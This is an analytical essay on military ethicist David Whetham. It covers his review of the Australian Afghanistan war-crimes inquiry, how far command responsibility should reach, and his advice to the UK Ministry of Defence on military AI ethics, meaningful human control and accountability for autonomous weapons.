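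King's College London says that the "Chief of the General Staff and Prime Minister" accepted all of Whetham's recommendations. However, the report went to the Chief of the Defence Force, then General Angus Campbell. Brereton put both parts of Whetham's first recommendation into his own list almost word for word, but didn't list the other two separately. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence response FAQ*, the department accepted the Inspector-General's findings and addressed every recommendation within its remit. The FAQ attributes the main political decisions to defence ministers and doesn't mention acceptance by a prime minister.

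The first recommendation was therefore accepted in substance, and the department's later reform of ethics education fits the second. King's claim is too strong for the third, because Brereton had proposed revoking the task group's Meritorious Unit Citation to show collective accountability, but the defence minister announced in April 2021 that the task group would keep it.

### How far the blame should reach

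Brereton held that responsibility lay "overwhelmingly" with patrol commanders. He found no evidence that officers at troop, squadron or task group level knew of the war crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them, and he did not think they had failed to take reasonable steps that would have prevented them. He still held them morally responsible for what happened under their command, a distinction that Campbell repeated in a statement from the Australian Department of Defence (2020). He was harsher on commanders of the Special Air Service Regiment in Australia who had encouraged a "warrior culture". He cleared higher headquarters, which lacked operational command and had, in his view, pursued complaints properly.

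In his review, Whetham suggests that responsibility extended higher up. He criticises measures of success "imposed from above" and reports that some military lawyers at Joint Operations Command had come to suspect "sanctioned massacres". Because so many people spoke of widespread knowledge, he found it very difficult to attribute the lack of oversight to simple disinterest. He also saw a wider failure of policy on detention, whereas Brereton held that responsibility lay with the Defence Force, not the government of the day.

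Anonymous interviews are not enough to show that any particular colonel knew about a murder. But Whetham argues more convincingly than Brereton on whether commanders should have known. Brereton excuses them partly because few people would have imagined such conduct by elite soldiers, which is a poor excuse after repeated complaints. The same names kept appearing in reports of killings, and staff dismissed complaints that came through the Red Cross and Afghanistan's human rights commission as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation.

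A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security policy publication, argued that concealment by small teams couldn't by itself explain why officers had missed the killings. The veteran and researcher Chris Elliott told the radio reporter Hadid, in *Australia's Military Reports Alleged War Crimes*, that such a pattern required "an entire cultural system of enablement". He and Patricia Gossman of Human Rights Watch wanted the whole chain of command held to account.

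A later IGADF inquiry into the culture of command reached the opposite conclusion: it did not find knowledge, "or even reasonable suspicion", of war crimes at any level from troop commander upwards. The full report is secret because it contains evidence from Brereton's inquiry, so outsiders can't see how the investigators dealt with the accounts that had troubled Whetham.

### Reforms and prosecutions by 2026

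As of August 2026, the Australian Department of Defence had closed 139 of Brereton's 143 recommendations. The other four concerned individual honours and were awaiting criminal investigations by the Australian Federal Police and the Office of the Special Investigator, which opened in January 2021. Two former members of the Defence Force faced war crimes charges.

The department had also introduced a confidential reporting process, new rules on rest between deployments and certificates that state commanders' accountability. A compensation scheme for victims and their families took effect in July 2024. That September the defence minister announced his decision on the accountability of commanders, but the department won't discuss individual cases. The Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel (2024) counted 63 further initiatives of the department's own. These are measures of administrative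 work, and the department expects cultural change to take longer to show.

In August 2025 a complaint about the conduct of Brereton's inquiry prompted a review by a former chief justice of Tasmania and a former integrity commissioner. They rejected the substance of every allegation, including bullying of witnesses and bias. The published summary (IGADF, 2026) describes many of the criticisms as anecdotal, unspecific or without primary evidence. The findings also support Whetham's review, which relied on the same interviews, although treating witnesses fairly doesn't guarantee that each of them was right.

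### Reform before an inquiry, and the British case

Whetham told The Forge that he dislikes media accounts in which armed forces change only after an inquiry reports. In his experience, they begin putting things right long before then. The Australian evidence partly supports him. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Irvine Report* (2020), Special Operations Command began its reforms in 2014–15, at "an organisational low point" and years before Brereton finished. But almost all the alleged crimes dated from 2009 to 2013, so the reforms came too late to prevent them. Whetham may also be inclined to think well of the institution. He praised its openness in his review, and the Chief of the Defence Force later gave him a commendation for his work.

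Britain has its own inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave. The Ministry of Defence's *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by UK Special Forces* (2022) gives the inquiry's subject as detention operations in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2013. Whetham calls his own involvement tangential. He helps with queries that arise, but mostly with continuing work on organisation and culture in the armed forces. He had already taken part in an ethics review by 22 Special Air Service, the regular SAS regiment, which contributed to its new handbook in 2018. This was four years before the ministry announced the inquiry, which is consistent with his account of his role.

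In evidence to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan, a senior officer known as N1466 alleged that the director of special forces had made a "conscious decision" to cover up potential war crimes (Moore, *Special forces chief made 'conscious' choice to cover up war crimes*). The inquiry's *N1466 Evidence Summary* states that he approached the director in 2011 but didn't take his concerns to the head of the army's military police until January 2015. If N1466 is right, people inside special forces saw the problem early and their leadership chose not to correct it. The inquiry was still releasing documents in March 2026, when Prospect published *A failed military police investigation*.

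## Advice on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

Whetham set out his early views on military AI in a 2019 essay with the strategist Kenneth Payne for Defence in Depth, the research blog of his department at King's. British policy was that a person would always make life-and-death decisions, or at least monitor the system and be able to intervene. Whetham and Payne thought this overlooked defensive systems, which can respond too slowly to be useful if they wait for a human operator. They expected autonomy to enter warfare through such systems and then spread, because there is no firm definition of a defensive weapon and no state wants to be left behind.

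They also doubted that people always make better ethical choices than machines. Machines don't get angry or tired, and tiredness, in their view, is the largest factor in bad ethical decisions. If machines are linked, they can all learn from one machine's mistake. A system that follows simple rules might therefore do better than people in most ordinary situations.

Whetham and Payne worried about the rare cases in which someone keeps asking questions after the evidence seems to have settled the matter, because they couldn't see how anyone would build a machine to do that. In 1982 Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British task force in the Falklands War, had legal permission to shoot down an aircraft that was approaching his ships on an apparently hostile course. He held his fire, and it turned out to be a Brazilian airliner flying from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. A year later the Soviet officer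 Stanislav Petrov refused to believe a warning system that showed a nuclear attack on the USSR, and didn't report the attack.

But they chose two cases in which human doubt worked. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing. A fair comparison would also count human failures.

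Whetham and Payne's point about the people who use AI has lasted better. A commander who sees a confident answer on a screen may lose the uncertainty that makes people cautious, just as drivers follow their satnavs into rivers. Whetham and Payne thought this loss of caution more dangerous than the wrong answer. They mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of machines designed to be unsure what people want and to find out before acting, but feared that such machines might be "indecisive ditherers". Language models can now list reasons for doubt on request, but this only helps a commander who thinks to ask and has time to read the reply.

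### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to give expert advice and challenge, and says the panel has no authority to make decisions. Its members include Whetham, senior officials and officers, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm. Whetham attended eight of the panel's first eleven meetings, missing those of March 2021, May 2024 and December 2025.

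The panel's first meetings dealt with five draft principles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), several members thought that the principle of "humanity" was unclear or too close to the law of armed conflict, and Taddeo wanted the ministry to separate responsibility from accountability. The ministry published the principles in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It had changed "humanity" to "human-centricity" and "accountability" to "responsibility", so the panel probably influenced the wording. Whetham's own contribution is harder to identify because, although the minutes give many speakers' initials, none of the legible remarks is attributed to him.

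Software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage illustrates the five principles. Human-centricity requires the team to consider how the software affects everyone involved, including the people in the vehicles and civilians nearby. Responsibility means that named people answer for the software at every stage and have a clear means of controlling it. Understanding requires operators to know enough about the software to tell, for example, when it is likely to fail. Bias and harm mitigation requires the team to look for unintended harms, such as a tendency to mistake tractors for military vehicles because the training images contained few farms. Finally, the team must show that the software is reliable and secure.

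According to the same document, the panel had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Whetham therefore shares some responsibility for the principles, but not for the British position on autonomous weapons, which he later criticised.

### From principles to a directive

Whetham called the principles a good foundation but said there was "still much work to do" in building them into the ministry's planning and practice (King's College London, *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Most of the panel's later meetings were about this work. In September 2023 members discussed case studies of three projects, on surveillance, command and control, and predicting where the forces would redeploy their people. In May 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the panel discussed urgent purchases, where there may be little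 time to test an AI system before troops need it. Someone argued that accepting a less reliable system for the sake of speed would be questionable.

In February 2025 the panel turned to agentic AI, systems that act towards a goal rather than only answering questions. Members discussed how using several agents together multiplies the points of failure, and how to train people to disagree with an agent. In December 2025 Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke about decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but don't fire at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the discussion included a warning that human oversight could gradually become secondary to the technology's requirements. Whetham isn't listed among the attendees, but he and Payne had feared something very similar in 2019.

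The main result of the Ministry of Defence's work is the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It applies to every defence project that includes AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and each defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this. The ministry had appointed eighteen of these officers by September 2024. Under a draft toolkit that the panel saw that month, a project with high ethical risks would need approval from more senior people, with support from ethics experts.

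The policy is based on meaningful human control, which requires that people keep enough understanding of a system, and enough power over it, to be responsible for what it does. The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. That approach is sensible for logistics software but harder to accept for weapons, since some tasks may be wrong for a machine however well engineers design it. The ministry concedes that such cases are possible, but thinks it much more likely that a team could find an acceptable way to proceed. It also admits that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

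### Principles as obstacles

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, obtained the minutes of the panel's first five meetings through a freedom of information request and published them in August 2023. The group complained that ethical guidance was advancing at "a snail's pace" while AI projects went ahead without it. It also accused officials of being secretive and timid about giving outsiders too much say. It blamed the ministry for the delays and thought the panel's members were keen to do their work.

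Drone Wars UK criticised an unnamed panel member for arguing that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". It replied that principles are pointless if they don't obstruct unethical conduct. The Ministry of Defence's minutes for July 2022 attribute the remark to Whetham, in a single line without context. He may only have meant that developers will avoid principles they regard as red tape, which would fit his later work with developers. But Drone Wars UK is right that ethical principles must sometimes stop a project, and the published minutes don't mention any project that these principles stopped.

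The ministry has since addressed some of the other complaints. In September 2023, a few weeks after the article, officials told the panel that they wanted to publish its minutes, and they had done so by May 2024. They published JSP 936 in November 2024.

The complaint that the panel lacks power still applies. Taddeo told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that defence also needed bodies with "a stick", able to veto or review operations. The Ministry of Defence's minutes for January 2024 show that officials were considering her proposal for a stronger ethics board, but the panel was still only advisory at the end of 2025. This was partly the members' choice. In July 2022 most of them preferred to remain a "community of expertise", partly to protect their independence and partly because formal powers would have obliged them to declare their interests in companies. The panel went more than nine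 months without meeting in 2025, and in December its members asked to meet more often.

### A card for developers

In spring 2024 the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) invited bids to create a training tool on AI ethics. Whetham led the King's team that won the contract in partnership with Compass Ethics. The Ministry of Defence's minutes for September 2024 record his plan to adapt the Centre's playing cards for people who build AI. He later compared the design to a tree, with military values as the roots, questions about putting the five principles into practice as the leaves, and case studies as the fruit.

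One of the foundation cards, *What makes the military a profession*, also covers what makes the state worth defending. According to the guidance, a professional force differs from mercenaries because it is committed to laws and values above any individual's authority, so soldiers must refuse unlawful orders. The state is worth defending because it represents its people and upholds the rule of law, which fits Whetham's view that the military oath is to something larger than a government.

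One reason this matters to a software engineer is that soldiers can't refuse to attack an unlawful target if they can't tell why the software chose it, so the engineer needs to show them. This connection isn't in the guidance, and a project team would have to make it in discussion. Dstl and King's intend the tool to start such discussions early in a project and warn that it doesn't replace a risk assessment.

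### Cautious optimism

On 8 September 2025 Whetham gave evidence in a personal capacity to APPG AI, the cross-party parliamentary group on artificial intelligence. He was "cautiously optimistic" that AI could help the armed forces act more ethically without making them less effective. He told the group's members that he would not spend five minutes on how terrible autonomous weapons are, as they might expect a military ethicist to do.

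His example was a research project on drones that evacuate casualties, with AI to help with triage (deciding who needs treatment first). A drone can fly where the danger is too great for a helicopter crew, but the casualty may have to travel without a medic. The review *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine* cites a study which found that many military casualties need no critical treatment on the way, so they might be suitable for drone evacuation. Somebody would still have to decide who can safely fly alone. Peter Lee, another panel member, has a separate project on triage by drone. When he presented it in January 2024, the panel discussed how to stop medics under pressure from trusting the machine too readily.

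Whetham had worked on drones before. He and his colleague Marina Miron won a public research grant to study their use in emergencies during and after the pandemic, and they published a paper on public perceptions of drones in 2023. He has also studied human augmentation, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. King's College London lists a 2022 pilot study he wrote with Sattler and others on staff officers' attitudes to neuroenhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve brain function. Consent is a difficulty because a soldier may not feel free to refuse a pill that a commander recommends. The AI panel briefly discussed augmentation in July 2022 and thought it might need similar governance to AI.

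BCS, the British professional institute for computing, reported a much stronger claim from the September meeting. It said Whetham's research had found that lethal autonomous weapons kept to British Army values better than British soldiers did, with no loss of military effectiveness. The claim isn't in the published brief of his evidence, which is not a full record, and the study doesn't appear to be public. BCS gives no details of the weapons, the soldiers or the tests, so the claim is not evidence unless the study appears. The Army's values include courage and selfless commitment, as another of the AI cards, *Ethics Foundations*, notes, and it is hard to see how a machine with no fear and no interests of its own could have either.

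### Officers, definitions and the off switch

Much of Whetham's evidence was about how poorly people in defence understand AI. He cited a study, completed that year, of students on the staff college's advanced course. They thought AI was relevant to their work but lacked the basic knowledge to use it well or ethically. He was especially worried because many of them would go on to make important decisions, including what to buy. He thought they would be vulnerable to "snake oil salesmen", each promising that only his system could give defence what it needed.

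He then criticised some of the ministry's lawyers for defining autonomy too narrowly. They consider a system autonomous only if it can set its own tasks in an unbounded environment, with no constraints and no human input, a test that almost nothing meets. The US Department of Defense's definition covers any system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes a ship's gun that detects incoming missiles and fires by itself within limits set by the crew. The lawyers' definition excludes the gun, which lets Britain say "we don't do killer robots" and avoid discussing such weapons.

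Whetham would prefer to admit that many systems have some autonomy within limits, and to ask whether people have appropriate control over them. This fits the research better. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), no definition of a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted, and the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. The ministry's published policy is also closer to Whetham's view than to that of the lawyers he criticises. In 2022 the ministry denied having "fully autonomous" weapons, but accepted that AI can give weapons some autonomy and that a ship might need defences that fire faster than a person can react. A better British definition wouldn't settle the international argument, though. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Christian Enemark told the House of Lords that problems of terminology had often frustrated the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held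 since 2014.

Whetham partly agreed with the ministry, which holds that the law of armed conflict applies to any technology and that autonomous weapons need no new legal framework. He thought the existing law could be enough, but said it would become "a comfort blanket rather than a protection" unless the ministry works out how human responsibility operates in practice.

His last concern was that Britain rarely owns all of its military technology or the infrastructure behind it, so someone else might control the "off switch" in a crisis. He invited the group to "try doing anything with the British military without Microsoft", or to imagine coordinating an organisation without WhatsApp and Signal.

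In its summary of his evidence, the group's secretariat ranked sovereignty above security and security above ethics, and wrote that ethics is irrelevant if a foreign entity can shut a system down. Neither statement is in Whetham's recorded words, and the second is wrong because a state that rents its AI from a foreign company can still use it to kill civilians, and would be responsible for doing so.

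### The military dog

Whetham holds that commanders and users remain accountable when an AI goes wrong. He was responding to the argument that developers will have to take the blame because nobody can court-martial an AI. He gave the example of a military dog, which is sentient and can act on its own initiative. If the dog attacks the wrong person, nobody court-martials it, and most people would find it peculiar to put all the blame on the breeder or the trainer. They would look at what the handler did and at the commander's decision to use a dog at all. Whetham sees no reason why AI should be "magically different", though he accepts that a developer's mistakes may also matter, as a trainer's can.

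This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a weapon's capacity to act by itself removes human responsibility. But blaming a handler is fair only because handlers can usually predict and control their dogs. A handler learns what excites a particular animal and can often call it off, and the dog can bite only one person at a time. A commander may have an AI system that a company has changed since the last exercise. It may fail in a way that nobody foresaw and pick out many targets before anyone notices. The ministry's own 2022 policy lists unpredictability among the main challenges of military AI, along with a possible "responsibility gap" between systems and the commanders responsible for them.

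Speed makes control even harder. The political theorist Elke Schwarz is a prominent critic of the idea that people can keep meaningful control over AI targeting. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, a commentary from her university, Queen Mary University of London, discusses Britain's plan for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons. Such webs can suggest targets so quickly that soldiers may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether an attack is lawful and right. A soldier who approves a target in five seconds is formally in control but has had little chance to judge it. A court could still hold that soldier accountable, but this would do little to protect the people at the target.

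Whetham could reply that the blame then belongs to whoever chose to use the system at that speed, just as it would belong to an officer who let an untrained dog loose in a crowd. The 2022 principles support him, since under them nobody should accept responsibility for an AI system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. This depends on commanders knowing enough to refuse, and Whetham's own evidence about the staff college suggests that many don't. JSP 936 requires defence organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI are suitably qualified. If he is right about his students, those organisations have a lot of teaching to do before officers know AI systems as well as handlers know their dogs.
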